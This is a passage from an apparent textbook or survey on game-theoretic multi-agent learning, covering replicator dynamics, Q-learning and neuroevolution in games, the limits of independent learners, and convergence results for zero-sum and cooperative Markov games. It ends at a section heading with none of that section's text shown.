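The shares xᵢ can also stand for one player's probabilities of taking each action, and the replicator equation then describes how that player learns. Cross learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, is an example. After taking an action and receiving a reward r between 0 and 1, the learner moves its probabilities a fraction r of the way towards always taking that action. If it took an action with probability 0.5 and received 0.4, the probability becomes 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. The expected change in the probability of action i is xᵢ(uᵢ − ū). Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that Cross learning becomes the replicator dynamics as the steps shrink to zero. Bloembergen and colleagues simulated pairs of Cross learners in three matrix games, with steps a thousandth of the usual size, and the learners' paths lay on the replicator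 curves.

Q-learning follows a related equation if the agent explores by the softmax (or Boltzmann) rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/T). The temperature T sets the amount of exploration. At a high temperature the agent acts almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. In a matrix game the small-step limit, apart from a constant factor that sets the speed, is

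xᵢ′ = xᵢ (uᵢ − ū) − T xᵢ (ln xᵢ − Σ xⱼ ln xⱼ)

The first term is the replicator equation. The second acts like mutation, raising the probability of rare actions and lowering that of common ones. At a rest point, every action has a probability proportional to exp(uᵢ/T). Game theorists call this a quantal response equilibrium, and it approaches a Nash equilibrium as T falls to zero.

The equation only approximates ordinary Q-learning because it assumes that the agent updates all its estimates at once. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so its estimates for rare actions lag behind. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning corrects this by dividing the step size by the action's current probability. Bloembergen and colleagues cite two independent proofs that this version ends near a Nash equilibrium in two-player, two-action games if the temperature falls over time.

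The best argument for the evolutionary approach is that blind selection and simple trial and error follow nearly the same dynamics, and when those dynamics lead to a stable point, that point is an equilibrium or close to one.

### Circling in zero-sum games

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, the second wins 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Let x and y be their probabilities of heads. Then

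x′ = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

y′ = −y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along a path, so play that starts away from the equilibrium at (½, ½) circles it forever. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) shows that this behavior is general in symmetric two-player zero-sum games. In suitable coordinates, the replicator equation describes a set of coupled oscillators, like linked pendulums without friction.

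The players' average strategies over time do approach the equilibrium. The log-odds of heads for the first player, ln(x/(1 − x)), change at the rate 2y − 1. After one full circuit they return to their starting value, so 2y − 1 must have averaged zero and y must have averaged ½. The same argument applies to x. But the players' current strategies are as exploitable after a thousand circuits as after the first, so finding an equilibrium this way requires recording the average strategies and using those instead.

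Softmax exploration removes the circling. *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which every player plays separate two-player matrix games with its neighbours in a network. If all the matrix games are zero-sum, the Q-learning equation converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium at any positive temperature. For other payoffs, the paper guarantees convergence only above a temperature that rises with the number of neighbours and with how far the payoffs are from zero-sum. In its simulations, 200 agents converged when each had few neighbours. The paper contrasts this with earlier work in which every player's payoff depended on all the others and convergence failed at low exploration with as few as five players.

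Outside zero-sum games, even the average can fail to converge to the equilibrium. *Preference graphs* (2025) describes two matrix games, named after Lloyd Shapley and James Jordan, in which the replicator dynamics approach a cycle of pure strategies instead of the Nash equilibrium.

### An entry game

Circling happens even when each player moves once, at the same time. A second problem appears only when players move in turn. The smallest example is a market with one incumbent and one potential entrant. If the entrant stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives both 0, or yield, which gives both 2.

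By backward induction, the entrant enters because the incumbent would then yield. But if incumbents fight with probability f, entering earns 2(1 − f), which is less than the payoff of 1 from staying out whenever f is above ½. Every such f gives a Nash equilibrium without entry, which subgame perfection excludes.

Now let one population supply entrants and another supply incumbents. Let x be the share of entrants who enter and f the share of incumbents who would fight. Entering earns 1 − 2f more than staying out. Fighting earns 2 less than yielding, but only if entry happens, so on average it earns 2x less. The replicator dynamics are

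x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2f)

f′ = −2x f(1 − f)

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that the quantity

K = (1 − x) / √(f(1 − f))

stays constant along each path. That is enough to find where a population ends up.

Suppose 10% of potential entrants enter (x = 0.1) and 90% of incumbents fight (f = 0.9). Then K = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Entry and fighting are both unprofitable at first, so x and f fall, but f falls more and more slowly as entry becomes rarer. Because K stays constant, √(f(1 − f)) must equal 1/3 when x reaches 0, which gives f ≈ 0.87. The population settles with no entry and about 87% of incumbents ready to fight if anyone entered.

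Suppose instead that half of the entrants enter and 60% of incumbents fight, so K ≈ 1.02. With x = 0, f(1 − f) would have to be about 0.96, but f(1 − f) can't exceed ¼, so the path can't end with no one entering. The share of entrants who enter dips to about 0.49 and f falls below ½. From then on, entering has a higher payoff than staying out, and the population moves towards a state where every entrant enters and every incumbent yields.

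The dividing line is K = 2. If 10% of entrants enter at the start, the threat survives when more than about 72% of incumbents start as fighters. When the starting values of x and f are each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, about 11% of starting points lead to a population that never enters.

Backward induction evaluates the incumbent's choice as if entry had already happened, so the payoffs from fighting and yielding always differ by 2. The replicator equation multiplies that difference by x, the probability of entry, so there is no selection on the incumbents when x = 0. The same is true at every decision point that play does not reach, and most decision points in a large game tree are unreached.

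### Mutation and exploration

Without entry, all incumbents earn the same, so nothing keeps the share of fighters, f, at 87%. Chance events can move it up or down, and if it drifts below ½, entrants can invade.

With steady mutation, the threat always collapses in this game. If a small fraction of each population keeps switching to a random action, a few entrants always enter, so fighters always earn slightly less. The random switching also moves f directly towards ½. Both effects reduce f until entering earns more than staying out. More generally, in games with perfect information, models that combine selection with rare mutation in large populations single out the backward-induction outcome.

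But this depends on how the mutation works. If staying out is worth 1.5 instead of 1, entry is deterred when only a quarter of incumbents fight. If incumbents also mutate ten times as often as entrants, the equations have a stable state in which about 43% of incumbents fight and hardly anyone enters, because mutation replaces the fighters as fast as the rare entrants eliminate them.

A softmax Q-learner's exploration has the same effect as mutation. If the entry game is written as a matrix game, the Q-learning equation has a single rest point, at which more than half of the entrants enter and fewer than half of the incumbents fight. At temperature T = 0.5, for example, 87% enter and 3% fight. Every path that starts with all actions in use leads to this point, so the incumbents' threat to fight cannot last, but it can take a long time to disappear. While entry is rare, the log-odds of fighting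 halve every 0.69/T units of time, so reducing T to a tenth of its value makes the wait ten times as long.

A DQN also has the advantage of keeping separate estimates for the information state after entry, where fighting is worth 0 and yielding is worth 2. Infrequent entry reduces the number of updates for that state but not the gap between the two values. Under the epsilon-greedy rule with ε = 0.1, an entrant that prefers to stay out still enters in 5% of games, and the incumbent soon learns to yield.

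The advantage shrinks as games get longer. A position six such unlikely moves away from normal play comes up in one game out of 64 million. Exploration therefore allows learning to continue near the usual line of play but rarely reaches distant parts of the tree.

### Replicator dynamics on the sequence form

Applying the replicator equation to a game tree in the ordinary way also requires listing every complete plan and tracking a share for each. Gatti, Panozzo and Restelli (2013), in *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games*, avoided this by working with sequence-form weights instead.

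The weights can't simply replace the shares in the equation. The weight of "check" must equal the sum of the weights of "check then fold" and "check then call", but this stops being true if each weight grows according to its own payoff. Gatti and colleagues give an example in which the weight of the empty sequence, which must always be 1, drops to 0 after one step because no game ends with that sequence.

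Their solution changes what counts as the payoff of a sequence. To evaluate "check then call" with the queen, take the player's whole current strategy and alter it only so that the player always checks the queen and always calls a later bet. Everything else, such as the treatment of the jack and the king, stays as it was. In discrete time the rule is

new weight of q = old weight of q × (payoff of the strategy altered to play q) / (payoff of the current strategy)

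with payoffs shifted so that they are positive. Gatti and colleagues proved that the new weights always form a valid strategy. They also proved that the result is the same, step by step, as if the ordinary replicator dynamics had run on the full table of plans. In Kuhn poker this means 13 weights per player instead of 64 shares, and the saving grows exponentially with the size of the game.

Because the two versions are equivalent, the one that needs less computation has the same faults. It cycles in zero-sum games, does not eliminate the incumbents' threat, and keeps any sequence with zero weight at zero.

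In two-player zero-sum games, averaging each player's strategies over time solves the circling problem. Lanctot (2014), in *Further Developments of Extensive-Form Replicator Dynamics using the Sequence-Form Representation*, showed that the discrete-time version of the dynamics is a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker games. Regret is the difference between what the best fixed choice would have earned over all rounds so far and what the player actually earned. The method tracks regret separately at every information state, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponents bring play there. If each player's average regret is at most ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε by deviating from the average strategies.

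In the entry game, the incumbent's weight would be x, so this method also learns nothing at points the opponent avoids. This is harmless for exploitability in a zero-sum game, because the guarantee applies to the payoff of the whole game. It would matter if the agent were meant to punish an opponent's mistakes.

Lanctot also extended the equations to more than two players and ran the first experiments with them, on Kuhn poker with two, three and four players. The average strategies came closer to equilibrium over time in all three versions, although a theorem supports this result only for two players.

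### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Sequence-form dynamics still require a number for every sequence, so they can't run on a game whose tree is too large to store. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) adapts the replicator equation to neural networks by changing one line of a common training method.

That method is the policy gradient. The network produces a score y(a) for each action, called a logit, and the action's probability π(a) is proportional to exp(y(a)). Training makes actions that do better than average more likely. With a single state, and with u(a) for the payoff of action a, each step of size η is

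policy gradient: y(a) ← y(a) + η π(a) [u(a) − ū]

Neural Replicator Dynamics: y(a) ← y(a) + η [u(a) − ū]

The two updates differ only by the factor π(a). Suppose an action has probability 0.01 and the opponent changes strategy, so that the action now earns 1 more than the average. Neural Replicator Dynamics raises its logit by η, whereas the policy gradient raises it by only 0.01η. An ordinary policy-gradient learner is therefore slow to return to an action it has nearly abandoned. It often needs to do so in a game against other learners, because a bad action can become the best reply when they change strategy.

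Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the delay in matching pennies against an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They gave the learner a third action that always loses. The policy gradient's regret then grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the regret of Hedge, a classical algorithm identical to the new method in a single-state game, stayed constant.

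With a table in place of the network, the method's average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, which is the same kind of guarantee as Lanctot's. The worst-case bound on a player's average regret is the number of the player's information states times the range of payoffs times √(2 ln A / N), where A is the largest number of actions and N is the number of iterations. In Kuhn poker, with six information states per player and payoffs from −2 to 2, this bound falls below 0.01 after about eight million iterations.

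The experiments with neural networks covered Kuhn poker (12 information states), Leduc poker, a slightly larger game with two betting rounds (936), and a five-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel (2,124). For each method, Hennes and colleagues trained 40 networks from different random starts, each with two layers with 128 hidden units. In some runs they reversed the sign of all rewards every 330,000 iterations, so that the agents had to unlearn what they knew. In all three games the new method approached equilibrium faster than the policy gradient and ended closer to equilibrium. It was also less sensitive to the amount of regularisation.

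These results are good evidence that the factor π(a) does harm in games. They are weaker evidence that the evolutionary approach can solve large games, since it was compared only with the unmodified policy gradient and the largest game is small enough to solve exactly. Because the average of a changing network is difficult to store, Hennes and colleagues also departed from the theory by adding an entropy term to the action values, which makes the current strategy itself converge. A second network had to learn those action values from play, as a DQN does.

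### Evolving the weights of a network

Neuroevolution is a separate method that shares little with the replicator equation except the idea of selection. It treats all the weights of a neural network as one long list of numbers, makes many randomly altered copies, lets each copy play, and favours those that score best. In a genetic algorithm, the best few copies become the parents of the next generation. An evolution strategy instead moves a single parent θ towards the alterations that did well:

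θ ← θ + (α / nσ) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

where εᵢ is the random alteration of copy i, Fᵢ its score, n the number of copies, σ the size of the alterations and α the step size.

Co-evolution means evolving several populations against each other, or one population against itself. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) traces it to Karl Sims's competing virtual creatures of 1994, whose bodies and controllers evolved together.

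Neuroevolution is appealing for games because, unlike Q-learning, it doesn't assume a fixed environment. It also runs easily on many processors at once. But each copy receives only one score for a whole game, whereas Q-learning uses every transition to update the value of a particular action in a particular state. The score shows only whether the altered network won or lost, so finding out which of thousands of decisions made the difference takes many more alterations. The problem from the entry game also recurs, because an alteration that affects only the reply to entry doesn't change the score if nobody enters.

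Bouwman (2024), in *Solving multi-agent reinforcements learning problems using Differential Evolution*, used differential evolution to match the near-optimal scores of a team version of Q-learning on two small cooperative tasks, but found the method suitable only for networks with few weights.

Scores in co-evolution also depend on the current opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a population of rock players gives way to paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each generation beats the one before without being better overall. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which has language models write and revise game strategies, attributes the difficulty of finding strategies that hold up against every opponent to such non-transitive relations. The usual remedy is a hall of fame, a collection of earlier winners that every new candidate also has to play.

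Klijn and Eiben (2021), in *A coevolutionary approach to deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared co-evolution directly with Ape-X DQN on eight two-player Atari games. Ape-X is a version of DQN that gathers experience from many copies of the game in parallel. They evolved a network with nearly the same design as the standard DQN, using an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm with populations of 200. The evolution strategy played each copy of the network against one earlier parent, and the genetic algorithm played each against three past winners. The scores below are averages against a player that moves at random.

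| Game | Evolution strategy | Genetic algorithm | Ape-X DQN | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joust | 5,362 | 4,910 | 3,846 | 3,951 |
| Combat Plane | 2.5 | 1.8 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Space War | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Basketball Pong | 0.0 | 2.1 | about 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Combat Tank | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Pong | 17.6 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| Tennis | 6.9 | −20.2 | 22.5 | −3.6 |
| Boxing | 0.7 | 1.0 | 80.0 | 0.0 |

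The evolution strategy beat the DQN in three games and the genetic algorithm beat it in four, but several of those margins are tiny, while the DQN's leads in Boxing and Tennis are large. The evolved networks also trained on 200 million frames, compared with the DQN's 80 million, and Klijn and Eiben took the DQN's scores from earlier work.

Klijn and Eiben suggest that evolution may do well because it doesn't depend on a stationary environment, though they say the reason is not fully understood. This doesn't easily explain Boxing, where the opponent also changes during training. For Boxing and Combat Tank, they argue that random play rarely scores a point, so most altered networks receive the same score and there is no basis for selecting among them. In Combat Tank, a player has to steer towards the opponent, drive into range, aim and fire before getting any reward. Training often stalled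 when play fell into a loop, with two boxers standing still or two Pong paddles at the same height returning the ball forever. Larger random alterations broke most of these loops, but not the ones that occurred with the evolution strategy in Boxing and Combat Tank.

A score against a random player is also weak evidence of how close a strategy is to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, every strategy averages 0 against such a player, so always playing rock scores the same as the equilibrium strategy.

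## Independent learning, its successes and its failures

Independent learning is the simplest way to use deep Q-networks in a game. An agent needs no model of the game and never sees the other players' rewards. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, note that it works even when the number of other agents is unknown, and that single-agent algorithms often need no changes. It also saves memory. With ten agents and five actions each, a table of joint actions would have 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, entries per state, while ten independent learners need 50 in total.

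### Two deep Q-networks playing Pong

Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early demonstration with the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Each paddle had its own DQN, which saw the whole screen. A player who missed the ball always received −1. The reward for scoring, ρ, varied between experiments. At ρ = 1 the game is zero-sum, while at ρ = −1 both players lose whenever either of them misses, so they share an interest in keeping the ball in play. After 12.5 million training steps, the two networks played ten test games:

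| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competitive agents served quickly and often played angled shots off the walls. The cooperative agents sometimes moved both paddles to the top edge and hit the ball horizontally to each other, apparently without end. The edge helps because a random exploratory move can then displace a paddle in only one direction. When ρ was zero or negative, the agents also stopped trying to serve, since they could gain nothing from a new point. The ball was still served after about 400 frames, which is roughly how long it takes for a random action to launch it.

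Tampuu and colleagues found that two DQNs can learn together and respond sensibly to their rewards. They tested each network only against its training partner, so it is unknown whether either was close to an equilibrium. The networks' reward estimates were also inconsistent. In the zero-sum version of the game, two equally good players should expect about 0, but in most situations both networks predicted about 0.5. Tampuu and colleagues attribute this to Q-learning's tendency to overestimate.

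### A moving target

Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee when the opponents learn too, because the value of an action then changes during training. In a sequential game, unlike a matrix game, an action's value can also change because an opponent plays differently in a later state. For example, moving to a certain state may be valuable because the opponent plays badly there. Once the opponent improves in that state, the move loses its value, even if the opponent's play in the earlier state hasn't changed.

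*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes each state as a matrix game whose payoffs include the value of future play. These payoffs change as the players learn, so convergence results for repeated play of a single matrix game don't apply.

The effect can be large even in small games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2003 experiment on a grid game with only one set of equilibrium Q-values. Independent Q-learning converged in 20% of trials, while Nash-Q, which computes an equilibrium in every update, converged in all of them.

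### Stale replay

A replay memory makes the problem worse, because it contains transitions from games against opponents who have since changed. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock until the DQN's memory of a million transitions is full, then switches to scissors permanently. The DQN has learned to play paper, which now loses every time. When a fraction f of the memory comes from after the switch, the average stored reward is 1 − 2f for paper and f for rock, the correct reply to scissors. Paper has the higher average until f reaches one third, so a network that fits its memory well keeps losing for about 333,000 rounds. A Q-learner with a table, a step size of 0.1 and no replay memory would stop playing paper after seven losses.

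Some early multi-agent studies therefore used a short memory or none at all. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested two alternatives that keep the old data. One reweights each stored transition by

(probability of the other agents' actions now) / (their probability when the transition was stored)

so that transitions the other agents would no longer produce count for little. The other adds a "fingerprint" to the network's input, consisting of the training iteration and the exploration rate ε at the time. The network can then learn different values for different stages of training.

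They tested fingerprints and reweighting in the video game StarCraft, where teams of three or five marines, each with its own DQN, fought an equal number of marines controlled by the game's built-in program. Agents without replay did worst. Agents with ordinary replay did better in every case, so learning from stale data was better than storing no data. With feed-forward networks, which see only the current observation, fingerprints improved results greatly and reweighting improved them slightly. Combining the two did not improve results further.

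With recurrent networks, which remember earlier observations, neither method helped the teams of three, but fingerprints helped the teams of five. A recurrent network can partly infer the stage of training from its teammates' behavior, because teammates that move erratically must come from an early stage.

Reweighting did less well because the weights vary widely. Suppose a teammate with ten actions once chose at random, giving each action a probability of 0.1, and now explores with ε = 0.02. Its preferred action now has a probability of 0.982 and a weight of 9.8, while each other action has a probability of 0.002 and a weight of 0.02. Foerster and colleagues limited the weights to between 0.01 and 2, but a few transitions still dominated training. Reweighting also requires access to the other agents' probabilities, which a strictly independent learner doesn't have.

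Neither result provides much evidence about competitive games. The marines shared a reward and faced an opponent that didn't learn. Their play also improved steadily, so the stage of training predicted teammates' behavior well. If opponents cycle through strategies, knowing the stage of training at which an old game was played is less useful for predicting what they will do next. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another method designed for teams, in which all agents draw their training samples from the same period of the same episodes.

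### Greedy strategies and cycling

Two learners can fail to settle even without a replay memory. Matching pennies, where the first player wins if the coins match, is again an example. Both players use Q-learning with a step size of 0.5 and always choose the action with the higher value, starting with values of 0.6 for heads and 0.5 for tails.

| Round | First player's values (heads, tails) | Second player's values (heads, tails) | Actions | Winner |
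|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.50 | heads, heads | First |
| 2 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.50 | heads, tails | Second |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.75 | tails, tails | First |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.75 | 0.30, 0.38 | tails, tails | First |
| 5 | 0.40, 0.88 | 0.30, 0.19 | tails, heads | Second |
| 6 | 0.40, 0.44 | 0.65, 0.19 | tails, heads | Second |
| 7 | 0.40, 0.22 | 0.83, 0.19 | heads, heads | First |

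In round 7 both players show heads, as in round 1, and another cycle begins. The loser's value for its current action falls until it switches, and the winner then starts losing. Over the first 18 rounds the first player wins ten times and the second eight times, and each chooses heads eight times. These frequencies are close to the equilibrium, but an opponent who knew a player's values could always predict its next action and would win every round.

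Softmax exploration lets a Q-learner mix actions, and in zero-sum matrix games it stops the cycling. But at low temperatures, the mixture is very sensitive to errors in the estimated values. In Kuhn poker, the second player should bluff with the jack one time in three after a check. At temperature T = 0.01, a softmax player does this only if its estimated value for betting is 0.007 lower than for checking. If the network overestimates the value of betting by 0.02, the player bluffs 79% of the time.

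Another remedy, called WoLF ("win or learn fast"), is to learn more slowly when winning than when losing. In two-player, two-action matrix games, the idealised version of this rule turns the cycle into a shrinking spiral. According to the economics survey's formula, a player who learns half as fast when winning cuts the distance from equilibrium to a quarter of its previous value on each circuit.

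Cycling can become chaotic when a game has several states. Geng, Chen and colleagues studied matching pennies with two states in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026). Their agents used actor–critic learning, in which one component estimates values and another adjusts the strategy. Without exploration, play followed regular cycles when the agents gave little weight to future rewards and became chaotic as that weight increased. Geng and colleagues proved that without exploration a fully mixed equilibrium cannot attract all nearby strategies. With a large enough entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, the agents converged to a mixed equilibrium.

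### Overfitting to training partners

Agents that do settle may have learned habits that work only with the partner they trained with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced a test for this, called joint-policy correlation, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They train several pairs of agents identically except for the random seed, then have the first agent of every pair play with the second agent of every pair and record their combined reward. The proportional loss is (D − O) / D, where D is the average combined reward for agents that trained together and O is the average for agents from different pairs.

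Their games took place in small grid worlds that the agents saw in first person. In laser tag, an agent scored by hitting the other twice with a beam. In the gathering game, agents collected apples. In the pathfinding game, both agents earned a point when both had reached their destinations.

| Game | Trained together | From different pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
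| Laser tag, medium map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

(For the medium map, the paper prints a loss of 62.5%, but its own averages give 61%.)

On larger maps the agents saw less of the world and lost more reward when paired with unfamiliar partners. They lost almost none in the gathering and pathfinding games, presumably because they hardly needed to react to each other. The agents learned with Reactor, which combines value learning with policy gradients, but Lanctot and colleagues noticed similar effects with DQN.

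A high loss doesn't prove that a pair was far from equilibrium. At the crossing with two drivers, "first goes, second waits" and "first waits, second goes" are both Nash equilibria. If one pair of agents learns the first and another pair learns the second, matching an agent from one pair with an agent from the other can cause a crash, even though each pair was playing an equilibrium. This mismatch can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. The combined reward can't serve as a measure in those games, since it is always zero.

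### What independent learners cannot do

Some of these failures occur because independent learners use limited information. A learning rule is uncoupled if a player's changes of strategy don't depend on the other players' payoffs, as in independent Q-learning. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no rule in a broad class of uncoupled rules converges to a Nash equilibrium in every matrix game. Leonte and colleagues cite a 2023 extension of this result to approximate equilibria.

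The 2003 theorem concerns deterministic rules that change strategies smoothly, so it need not apply to random search. In *Paths to Equilibrium in Games*, Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues (2024) consider players who keep their strategy if it is a best response and may otherwise switch to any strategy. They prove that in every finite matrix game, from any starting point, some sequence of such switches ends at a Nash equilibrium.

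Their proof constructs a path to equilibrium by deliberately making more players dissatisfied. Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads, so the first player wins and has no reason to change. If the second player now shows tails 60% of the time, neither player is best responding, so both are free to switch and can jump straight to the equilibrium, where each shows heads half the time. The theorem shows only that such a path exists. A blind search could take an extremely long time to find it, especially in a sequential game.

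A less ambitious goal is "no regret", which means that every player's average regret shrinks to zero. In matrix games, independent learners can achieve this efficiently, and their average joint play then approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Foster and colleagues proved that the result doesn't extend to Markov games:

- With two players who use Markov strategies, no polynomial-time algorithm can give every player vanishing regret, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.
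- With three players the same holds even if strategies may depend on the whole history, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve PPAD efficiently either.
- If the game is unknown, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of players. This result requires no assumption about PPAD.

The proof converts a no-regret algorithm into a method for finding Nash equilibria. If the algorithm runs for T episodes, the average of its play is a coarse correlated equilibrium that mixes only T sets of independent strategies. Foster and colleagues take a matrix game that is hard to solve and build a Markov game in which the players repeat it within each episode. A player who deviates can watch the opponent's moves and soon predict them almost as well as if the player knew which of the T strategies was in use, so correlation no longer prevents the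 player from gaining by deviating. If the player still can't gain, the players' independent strategies must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the original matrix game.

The first two results hold even if one computer knows the game and controls all the players. They don't contradict Daskalakis and colleagues' efficient algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria, because in that algorithm the players share random numbers. Without shared random numbers, the players would need an enormous number of independent strategies to imitate this coordination.

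Slower algorithms remain possible. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, give a fully independent method for any Markov game with a fixed horizon of H steps. After T episodes, its distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). Reducing that distance tenfold takes about 22 times as many episodes when H = 1 and about 20 billion times as many when H = 10. With discounting, the players can ignore distant rewards, and the total work becomes quasipolynomial in the accuracy.

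Yorulmaz and colleagues also argue that polynomial time is impossible, assuming that End of the Line takes nearly exponential time. End of the Line can be written as a 3-SAT problem, so a sufficiently fast algorithm for 3-SAT would refute that assumption. Since the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, this lower bound is less secure than the results of Foster and colleagues, which assume only that PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithms.

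### Two learning speeds

In two-player zero-sum Markov games, independent Q-learners can reach a Nash equilibrium if they learn at two speeds. In the method of Sayin and colleagues, each player keeps a value q(s, a) for each of its own actions and a separate value v(s) for each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it updates

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + (α / π(a)) [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ]

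v(s) ← v(s) + β [ Σ π(a) q(s, a) − v(s) ]

where π gives the player's current softmax probabilities. Dividing by π(a) is the same correction as in frequency-adjusted Q-learning. The step size β shrinks faster than α, so the state values change more and more slowly compared with the action values.

Because the state values v change slowly, each state temporarily behaves like a fixed matrix game, in which softmax Q-learners converge. The slow updates of v then resemble value iteration, which solves a zero-sum Markov game when its rules are known. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't separate fast and slow updates in this way, because its target uses the maximum of the same values it is updating. A DQN's target network similarly slows changes to the target, but the theorem covers only tabular learning.

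Sayin and colleagues proved that the state values converge, and so do weighted averages of the players' strategies. If the temperature falls to a small positive level, the players end up near an equilibrium. If it falls to zero slowly enough, they reach one exactly, but this requires every state to remain reachable whatever the players do. Most board games violate this condition, because some moves rule out later positions. Both players must also see the state, which excludes poker.

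The two speeds separate slowly. In the simulations, α was c^(−0.9) and β was 1/c after c visits to a state, so after a million visits β was still a quarter of α. The test game had only five states with three actions each. The theorem also does not bound the number of steps, but *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) bounds the number of samples for a related method. Its guarantee applies to the players' latest strategies instead of an average.

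Earlier work broke the cycles by giving the agents different learning rates. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports convergence results of this kind for zero-sum and cooperative two-player games. But this approach requires someone to choose which agent learns faster. Sayin and colleagues avoid that choice by having both players follow the same rule, and neither player needs to know that it has an opponent.

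The convergence guarantee depends on payoffs being zero-sum. Each state then has a single equilibrium value, so the slow updates have a fixed target, and each sweep brings the values closer to it. In a general-sum game, the same state can have several equilibria with different values. The players may learn towards different ones, so the sweeps are not guaranteed to converge.

### Convergence outside zero-sum games

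Independent learners can also converge when their interests coincide. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) uses one learning rule for two-player zero-sum games and for games in which any number of agents receive the same reward. The agents don't need to know which kind of game they are playing. As before, each agent updates its action values quickly and its state values slowly, but it also moves its strategy in small steps towards the action that currently looks best. The strategy becomes a running average of greedy choices, so it can be mixed even though each choice is deterministic. The players end up close to an equilibrium, with an error proportional to the exploration rate.

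When all rewards are shared, whatever helps one agent helps the others, so they have no reason to keep countering each other's changes. They can still get stuck in a worse equilibrium. If two agents each receive 10 when both choose A, 5 when both choose B, and nothing otherwise, both choosing B is an equilibrium because neither gains by switching alone.

Agents with a common goal can also cycle if they all change strategy at once. Suppose two agents are rewarded for choosing the same side, but one is on the left and the other is on the right. If both switch to their best response, they miss each other again, and this can repeat forever. According to *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026), agents that move only part of the way towards a best response avoid such cycles and converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in Markov potential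 games, where a single function tracks how much any player gains by changing strategy alone.

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) removes the moving target by dividing training into long batches. All agents keep their strategies fixed during a batch, so each faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can estimate its values reliably. Between batches, an agent moves the values that guide its play a fraction of the way towards the new estimates. The agents must agree on when batches begin and end, which is a mild form of coordination.

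With long enough batches, the agents converge to an equilibrium among epsilon-greedy strategies in any weakly acyclic game. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any set of deterministic strategies, some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads to an equilibrium. Matching pennies is not weakly acyclic because its best responses cycle forever. Martucci and colleagues also found that the size of the fraction can affect which equilibrium the agents reach, although it doesn't change the set of equilibria.

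Independent learning is easier still when agents barely affect each other. *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling* (2026) analyses agents whose actions only slightly influence a shared environment. Their Q-values converge to within a distance that depends on how strong this influence is. If the best action is the same for all values within that distance, the Q-values converge to a fixed point.

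## Solving a small game inside every Q-learning update

In the two-speed method of Sayin and colleagues, independent learners gradually approach the equilibrium of the matrix game in each state. A learner that can see the other player's actions can compute that equilibrium directly. It keeps a Q-value for every joint action, so its Q-values for a state form a payoff table. Its update target uses the equilibrium value of that table instead of the maximum used in ordinary Q-learning, so the target doesn't depend on the opponent's current strategy.

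### One update by hand

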